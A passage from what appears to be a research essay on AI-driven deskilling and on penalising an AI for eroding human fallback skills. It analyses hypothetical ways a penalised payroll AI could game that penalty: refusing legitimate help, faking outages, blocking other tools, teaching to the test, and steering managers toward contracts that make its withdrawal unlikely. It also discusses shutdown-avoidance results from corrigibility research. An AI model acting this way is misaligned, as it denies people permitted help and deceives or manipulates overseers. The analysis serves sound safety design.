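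In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down and so pass on mainly by working together. They drew on interviews with weapons designers and the history of several countries' programmes. If all design work stopped for long enough, they argued, the last people with this knowledge would retire, and anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of it. In support, they pointed out that most later programmes took longer than the original American one, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. That comparison is suggestive, but the later programmes generally had less money and fewer people, which would also have slowed them down.

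These cases make a delay of several years plausible for highly specialised work. They are weak evidence about ordinary office skills, because secrecy limited the records, few people ever did the specialised work, and a small error could ruin the product. Case studies also tend to cover capacities that somebody eventually restored. If an organisation loses a capacity and gives up on it, there may be no rebuilding programme to study.

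### Software, records and hand controls

The accountants studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who had forgotten how to do routine tasks, are closer to the payroll clerks. Their company had used a highly automated package to account for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, by Crowston and Bolici, summarises the case: the loss extended to the whole organisation and caused disruption when the company replaced the package with a less automated one. The accountants still had software, but it required steps they no longer understood. A fallback system that assumes a skilled user may therefore do little to help people who have lost the skill.

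Staff who relearn a task from old records may learn the AI's errors too. *AI Debris* warns that organisations often store an AI's outputs in their databases as if they were facts, and any errors remain there after they remove the AI. If the payroll AI misclassified the night shift's overtime for a year, clerks who taught themselves from last year's files would learn the mistake. To avoid this, the office would need records from before the AI, or someone able to recognise the error.

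People's ability to use their skills can depend on physical equipment. On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the companies switched to manual operation and sent crews to substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. They restored power within hours, although their remote-control systems remained impaired for much longer. The companies could do this because the breakers had working hand controls and the crews knew how to use them.

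The attack influenced policy in the United States, where many utilities rely more heavily on automation. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill in December 2019, set up a pilot programme for national laboratories to study ways of isolating the grid's most important systems from attack. These methods include analogue devices and manual controls. Both the attack and the law concern conventional automation, but a grid operator that handed its decisions to an AI would need similar equipment if the AI were withdrawn.

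Hand controls and trained crews are of little use without each other. Suppose it takes 26 weeks to train a crew and 104 weeks to order and install hand controls. If a utility starts both on the day the AI is withdrawn, recovery takes 104 weeks, and keeping a crew trained beforehand would not shorten that. If the hand controls are already in place, keeping a crew trained saves 26 weeks. The relearning cost of a skill therefore can't be calculated separately from the equipment it requires.

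### Four kinds of irreversibility

People may call a loss irreversible when recovery is merely slow. A clerk who needs 26 weeks of practice to regain a skill can still recover it. The simulated people in *The enrichment paradox* also recovered, in 28 time units if they retained a good deal of capacity and 78 if they retained very little. When recovery is slow, the loss shrinks as soon as people start to practise, so the only question is whether they can wait for the recovery to finish.

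Recovery is more fragile when it depends on people who can still teach the work, because they may leave before it starts. An office whose only payroll expert is 63 years old can train newcomers in 65 weeks if it starts now. If it waits three years, the expert may have retired, and the newcomers will have to work out the job by themselves. The office could recover in both cases, but recovery would take much longer if the AI were withdrawn three years later. A penalty has to account for who can still teach, as well as how well the staff perform.

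A third kind of loss persists because no one will pay to reverse it. Suppose retraining the clerks costs £60,000, and the AI's vendor expects to restore service in three months. An outside bureau that still does payroll by hand charges £20,000 for that period, so the office uses the bureau and doesn't retrain. If the vendor then announces another three-month delay, the office makes the same choice for the same reason. After a year of such delays, the office has spent £80,000 and its clerks still can't do the work. A calculation that assumes people act optimally would count this capacity as recoverable, but one based on what they would actually do might not.

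True impossibility is rarer, because it requires the loss of something irreplaceable, such as the only record of a past agreement or the only person who remembered it. Whether a loss is irreversible in this sense depends on how the designer describes the goal. Suppose the only colleague who knew why the night shift's overtime arrives a week late has died without writing it down. Nobody may ever be able to meet the goal of learning the reason, but if the goal is to pay the night shift correctly, the office can agree on a new rule within days. The Fogbank engineers likewise didn't have to recover everything their predecessors had done, as long as the new material worked.

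| Condition | No deadline, best possible effort | No deadline, likely behaviour | Four-week deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs teachers, and one remains | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs teachers, and none remain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No one will pay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truly impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row without teachers is based on the assumption that people can't reinvent the skill. If they can, as in the Fogbank case, the skill recovers very slowly and the row's first entry rises to 1. An undiscounted measure based on the best possible effort therefore misses most of the losses an organisation would care about, including the loss that persists for lack of money.

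### When the last expert leaves

Relearning cost can jump when the last expert leaves, because one teacher is often enough. In the payroll example, newcomers need 65 weeks to learn with an expert teaching them and 208 weeks without one. If one expert can teach a whole class, going from five experts to one doesn't change the relearning time, but losing the last one adds 143 weeks. With γᵣ at 0.98 and one week for the task itself, reachability stays at 0.26 until the last expert leaves, then drops to 0.01. Under a penalty based only on the present state, the AI gets no warning before that drop.

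Accounting for the chance that people will leave makes the warning come earlier. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, and the office trains no replacements.

| Experts now | Chance that all leave within a year | Expected added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | less than a day |
| 3 | 0.8% | about 1 week |
| 2 | 4% | about 6 weeks |
| 1 | 20% | about 29 weeks |

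The expected delay grows about fivefold with each departure, so it is already noticeably longer with two experts than with three. This assumes that experts leave independently, which is optimistic. Experts who joined in the same year may retire in the same year, and an employer that decides it no longer needs payroll specialists may dismiss them all at once. If two experts always leave together, the chance of losing both is 20% and the expected delay is the same as with one expert.

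An office can reduce the jump by hiring from elsewhere. If it could find an experienced clerk in eight weeks, reachability after the last expert's departure would be 0.83. But this depends on other employers having kept people in practice. If every office in the country delegates its payroll to AI, each could hire a replacement from the others, but not if they all needed one at the same time. Britain was able to bring in submarine designers from Electric Boat because the United States had kept building submarines.

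## How a penalised agent would behave, and which capacities to protect

An AI that is penalised when people's fallback capacity falls will avoid the penalty in whatever way loses it the least reward, which may not be the way its designers intended. There are no experiments to go on, so this section predicts the agent's behaviour mainly from the formula. The payroll examples and their figures are again invented.

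### Cheap ways to lower the penalty

The AI may refuse help that people are right to want. Suppose a clerk asks it to translate a letter from a former employee in France. The translation is worth 0.02 to the office, but the missed practice lowers the clerk's chance of translating such a letter alone by 0.02. If translation has a weight of 0.5 in the penalty and β is 3, the penalty is 0.03, so the AI declines. If the office lowers the weight to 0.05 because it could do without French while the AI was withdrawn, the penalty falls to 0.003 and the AI helps.

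Weights don't stop the AI from handing back an important task at a bad time. With β at 2, returning a month of payroll to the clerks reduces the AI's penalty by 0.12 and its reward by 0.083, so it may hand back December's payroll while half the clerks have flu. A task reward that varies by month would correct this. If the AI's help in December is worth 0.25, it does December's payroll and returns a quieter month. Refusing to help can also be counterproductive. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding direct answers discouraged weaker learners and made them rely on the system more.

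The same arithmetic can lead the AI to impose practice that nobody wants. If the manager tells it to do every month's payroll, it can still gain by faking an outage, since the clerks then have to do the work. Each fake outage gains it 0.12 − 0.083, or about 0.04. This behaviour is limited because the AI gets no credit for raising the clerks above the level they would have had without it. One repair is to cancel the penalty whenever the AI offers practice and the clerks decline. But the AI would then do best by making offers that people are sure to turn down, such as late in the afternoon before a public holiday. It would be safer for the employer to set the practice calendar and check the cause of every outage.

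The AI may also obstruct other tools to offset its own damage. Suppose the clerks choose to use a separate spreadsheet assistant, which lowers their unaided chance of a correct month from 0.90 to 0.80 whether or not the payroll AI exists. The payroll AI lowers it further, to 0.62, and is charged the difference, 0.18. If it blocks the spreadsheet assistant, the clerks' chance rises to 0.72 and the charge falls to 0.08.

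The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It compares blocking the assistant with doing nothing that month. Because the clerks would be less skilled if the payroll AI did nothing, blocking counts as an improvement, and the formula ignores improvements. However, stepwise penalties give less credit for practice than monthly penalties measured against a world where the AI was never deployed. An office that prefers the monthly penalties should at least deny the payroll AI any control over other software.

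Finally, the AI can preserve the skills that the office measures and let others decay. Suppose it can allocate 20 hours of practice a month, and each hour preserves the same amount of whichever skill the clerks practise. If the office tests only ordinary month-end closings, the AI will spend all 20 hours on those and none on disputes with the tax office. The office can respond by choosing test tasks at random from everything the clerks have delegated, after the practice is over. If it tests four of 20 tasks and multiplies each loss it finds by five, the expected penalty is the same as if it had tested all 20. However, this can't protect a skill that is missing from the list of delegated tasks, such as coordinating several tasks on the same day.

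### Withdrawal as a forecast or a supposition

If an office weights the penalty by the probability of withdrawal, the AI can reduce the penalty by making withdrawal less likely. An office might reasonably want this weighting, since a loss matters less if the AI will almost certainly keep running. Suppose there is a 10% chance of withdrawal this year and the loss would be 0.36. The weighted penalty is β × 0.10 × 0.36, or 0.036β. Returning a month of payroll to the clerks lowers the loss by 0.06, which cuts the penalty by 0.006β. Persuading the manager to sign a five-year contract lowers the chance of withdrawal to 1%, which cuts the penalty by 0.032β. The contract cuts it more than five times as much and lets the AI keep all of its work. Once the contract is signed, a month of practice cuts the penalty by only 0.0006β, so the AI has even less reason to keep the clerks in practice.

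A suppositional penalty avoids this by measuring how much people would lose if the AI stopped on a given date, however unlikely that is. The penalty is then 0.36β with or without the contract. The designer can still scale the penalty down, for example by multiplying it by 0.10, as long as the multiplier is a constant and not the AI's current forecast. If the designer updates the constant every year from the record of outages and cancellations, a far-sighted AI has a reason to influence the record.

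Carey and Everitt describe a method with a similar structure, called causal indifference. The agent maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

Here H is the person's decision, with 1 for letting the agent continue and 0 for requesting shutdown. Rᴺ is the agent's normal reward, and Rˢ penalises it for failing to shut down. The "do" means that the calculation fixes the decision instead of predicting it, so the agent gains nothing by influencing what the person decides. Carey and Everitt prove that the method can produce an agent that shuts down safely on request if obedience is possible and the agent's best policies keep people vigilant and make shutdown safe. They note that such an agent would avoid creating subagents that resist shutdown.

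Setting the withdrawal by hand can give a different measure of the loss than looking only at cases where a withdrawal happens. Suppose the payroll AI chooses when to go down for maintenance and always picks the week after the clerks' annual practice. Records of real withdrawals would show a small loss, even if the clerks were badly out of practice for the rest of the year. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a related problem, in which an agent with an off button can build a small arm that presses the button if the agent loses a gamble. The agent always gambled, even at bad odds, under one correction meant to make it indifferent to the button.

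Compensating an AI for being withdrawn is also fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple scheme in which an agent that reaches a state with an off button can shut down and receive the reward it would have expected from continuing. The agent may still avoid reaching that state. In one example, it accepts shutdown only because the route that avoids the button carries a small penalty. A payroll AI under such a scheme might not resist cancellation but still steer the office towards a contract without a cancellation clause.

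The suppositional penalty removes only the incentive that the penalty itself creates. The AI still has a reason to avoid withdrawal, because it earns its task reward only while it runs. The incentive can also reverse. If the monthly charge has reached 0.18 and a month's work earns 0.083, the AI loses about 0.10 every month it runs and would do better to get itself cancelled. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to bring it about. A designer could move towards this goal by calculating the task reward as if the AI will keep running and the penalty as if it will stop, over the same fixed period. Neither figure would then depend on whether the withdrawal happens.

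### Obsolete skills and shared dependence

Whoever designs the penalty must also decide which losses matter. *No, AI won't deskill students* argues that the worry about deskilling is about losing a capacity that people still need. It accepts that people also value skills for independence, for pleasure or for their link to a tradition. But giving a task to a machine only raises the question of whether, and where, anyone still needs the human capacity. On this view, a payroll clerk who forgets long division has lost nothing that the office should count, and may reasonably choose to forget it.

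*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) draws on debates about the aims of education to argue that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills". It accepts using a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner, but objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. This standard covers more than fallback capacity, because someone might need to learn to write an essay even if the AI were certain never to fail.

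Calculators are a good test of the penalty because it could easily count a loss that doesn't matter. If the goal is to divide two long numbers on paper, people who grew up with calculators may well do worse than people who never had them, and the formula counts a loss. But if the goal is to pay everyone correctly, payroll clerks still have calculators after the AI stops, so their weak long division makes no difference. The designer should therefore define goals by their results and leave calculators off the list of systems to withdraw.

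A good reason to leave the skills that calculators replace off the list of protected capacities is that calculators work without a network, cost little and come from many makers, so no single failure or government order could remove them all at once. Accuracy alone is not enough, because an AI on a company's servers could be just as accurate and still disappear for every customer on the same day. The classroom studies that Margondai and colleagues cite are reassuring about calculators but may not apply to generative AI.

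People have always relied on skills they don't have themselves. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that human capability lies partly in networks of people who supply what others lack. He gives the classic example of a pencil, which nobody could make alone because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. This is a good argument against requiring every clerk to keep every skill. But it also means a network can lose a capacity that each member assumed somebody else had kept.

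An example with ten offices shows how that can happen. Keeping one office's clerks in practice costs £5,000 a year. Practised clerks can help other offices if the AI is withdrawn, so each office that keeps them reduces every office's expected losses, including its own, by £2,000 a year. An office acting alone would spend £5,000 to gain £2,000, so it lets their skills lapse. If all ten reason this way, they all become dependent on the AI, and each is £15,000 a year worse off than if all had kept their clerks in practice.

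*Managing the Human Fallback* finds a similar gap between private and shared benefits. Because workers can take their skills elsewhere, part of the benefit of preserving those skills goes to the worker or to another employer. But workers who learn little in a job that AI mostly does have a reason to leave for one that teaches more, so an employer that wants to keep them may have to give them real work.

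People also may not make these choices entirely freely. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can change what people want, so people can lose control even when it does what they want. In their simulations, AI systems changed people's values drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They conclude that preserving human agency has to be a separate objective. The simulations are simple, but they are a reason for caution about consent given after years of dependence. For example, a clerk who has not done payroll since 2025 may sincerely see no point in relearning it.

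The obsolescence argument seems right about skills that independent tools can replace, but weaker for skills that others rely on or would need years to rebuild. The payroll office should give protecting its knowledge of the overtime rules priority over protecting its skill at long division. It should also protect its ability to tell whether the AI's work is correct, which matters even if nobody ever withdraws the AI.

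A fair account should also include what people learn from AI. Maier and colleagues cite one trial in which an AI tutor outperformed active classroom teaching, and another in which AI-written mathematics hints helped students about as much as hints from human tutors. If a clerk learns from the AI how to write a small payroll program that runs on the office's own computer, the chance of paying people correctly during a withdrawal rises, and the formula automatically reduces the loss. If the clerk learns Spanish instead, the payroll loss stays at 0.36. Because Spanish doesn't help the office run payroll, the office should record it as a separate gain and not subtract it from that loss.

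*The enrichment paradox* uses a simulation of two skills that compete for the same hours to test the more general argument that delegation frees time for other skills. When the AI took over only one skill and people spent all the time they saved on the other, average skill rose slightly above its starting level. When the AI could do both, both skills collapsed however people divided their time. This result depends on the model's assumption that people delegate whatever the AI does better. The simulation suggests that the argument works best for narrow tools like calculators.

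### Guarded tutors and feedback

Designers can also change how an assistant helps. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, high-school students who had used unrestricted GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on exams without it than students who had never had AI. Students whose tutor gave hints and withheld direct solutions showed no such decline, though Maier and colleagues point out that they did not outscore the students without AI either. Several companies now offer similar learning modes, including ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, but users may get around the guardrails if an unrestricted assistant is available.

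Maier and colleagues tested ways to preserve skill without withholding AI help. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more alone. All but a control group could use an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. After each problem, some participants received feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

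| Group | Practice problems with a full answer requested | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Among participants with AI, those who received feedback solved about 65% of the test problems, compared with about 60% for those who didn't. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by half (1.51). Both results passed preregistered one-sided tests, but the evidence is borderline because the 95% confidence interval of the odds ratio for test performance runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which includes 1 (no effect). The test also came straight after practice, so the benefit may not last.

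The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as with AI alone. But after asking for one, participants asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without. Participants who could earn points used the assistant less overall, but full answers still made up 63% of their requests, and they did no better on the test. This suggests that putting a price on delegation may not preserve skills, though these points had no cash value and a real price might work better.

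The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered as much as the feedback. Having AI did not significantly lower test scores in this study, but it did in the fraction trials by Liu and colleagues, where most users said they had mainly asked for answers. Here, fewer than 40% of participants in the group with AI alone ever asked for a full answer. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly may discourage people from doing so. A payroll AI could similarly show the relevant overtime rule first and give the finished figure only when a clerk asks for it.

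### Reserved practice and reserve staff

Employers can also reserve some work for people. *The enrichment paradox* simulates this with an AI capability of 0.9 and people who start with a skill of about 0.8. Average final skill was 0.16 without reserved practice, 0.22 when people did 10% of tasks without AI, 0.31 at 20% and 0.53 at 40%. The paper's headline result is that 20% practice preserves 92% more capability than no practice, but people at that level still lost more than half of their original skill. These figures depend on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, so they don't justify choosing 20% in a real office.

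Reserved practice has a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots fly manually more often when their workload is low. In the payroll office, the main drawback is extra mistakes. If the clerks stay at 0.90 and do a fifth of the months, they will cause about one additional faulty month every four and a half years. The office could avoid most of these by having the AI check the clerks' finished work.

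Another option is to concentrate the practice in a trained reserve. Whether this preserves more skill than spreading the practice depends on how fast people forget relative to how fast they learn. Suppose an office with four clerks keeps a quarter of its work for people. It can give each clerk a quarter of their old workload, or give one clerk a full workload and the others none. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with fixed delegation, if forgetting is twice as strong as learning (Δ = 2), spreading the work leaves every clerk with a skill of 0.14. Concentrating it leaves one clerk at 1 and three at 0, an average of 0.25. If forgetting is half as strong as learning (Δ = 0.5), spreading the work is better, at 0.40 against 0.25.

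The average also doesn't show that one skilled clerk held in reserve can't do four people's work on the first day of an outage. A second practised clerk would cost more but would also protect the office if the first one left.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that the AI system help preserve people's skills. It would occasionally assign people tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI, accepting some inefficiency. For junior staff, it would track each person's progress, choose tasks just beyond their current ability and withdraw its help as they improved. Experts who judge the AI's work would have to explain their reasoning or describe how the work might fail. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who are asked to check too much may start approving work without thought.

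These proposals are plausible but untested. Choosing tasks by ability could preserve more skill than reserving every fourth month, because it gives people practice where they need it. But it would require detailed records of each employee's mistakes, which staff may not want their employer to have. It would also let the system that displaces practice decide how much practice is enough, so an office using it would need an independent check.

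### Rewards, tests and rules

Unlike a manager's rule, a penalty in the AI's reward can influence every request, including hundreds a day that no manager sees. It could teach the AI to give a hint to a trainee and a finished answer to an expert in a hurry. But nearly every penalty would be based on a model's prediction rather than a test. The vendor would usually control the reward, and a vendor that earns money from each use has little reason to set a high penalty. The penalty would also apply to only one of the systems the clerks depend on.

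If the office regularly tests the clerks without AI, it can observe what they can do unaided instead of predicting it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) shows that this is possible on a large scale by following learners on an online platform through years of practice with AI available, then measuring their performance in evaluations without it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, considers the loss of an existing skill the most visible kind of harm, because learners do worse on assessments they used to pass. It also considers this loss the simplest to repair in principle, by restoring the missing practice. For skills that junior staff never learned, the employer still needs a comparison group.

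Institutions can turn the results into rules. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that people must handle alone before they get access to AI, and procedures that make workers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. A rule that fixes the share of work people do also breaks the loop between delegation and skill loss, which Huang and Vishnoi consider the source of the long-run danger.

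Mitelut and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI systems should increasingly make these evaluations because people cannot reliably tell when they are losing control. Their argument has merit for slow losses across a whole society, which an annual test of payroll clerks would miss. But they acknowledge that evaluating everyone's agency may be computationally intractable. For a defined task such as payroll, a test with the AI off is more trustworthy than the AI's own estimate, particularly if the AI's reward depends on that estimate.

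It therefore seems better to count the loss mainly through tests and rules, and to reward the AI only for how it helps within them. To keep the year-end loss within the earlier limit of 0.12, the payroll office could have the clerks run payroll themselves every third month, and increase their share if the yearly test shows a larger loss. The AI would then have no penalty to reduce by faking outages or blocking other tools. Its vendor could still profit from coaching clerks for the test, so the office should have someone independent choose the test tasks.
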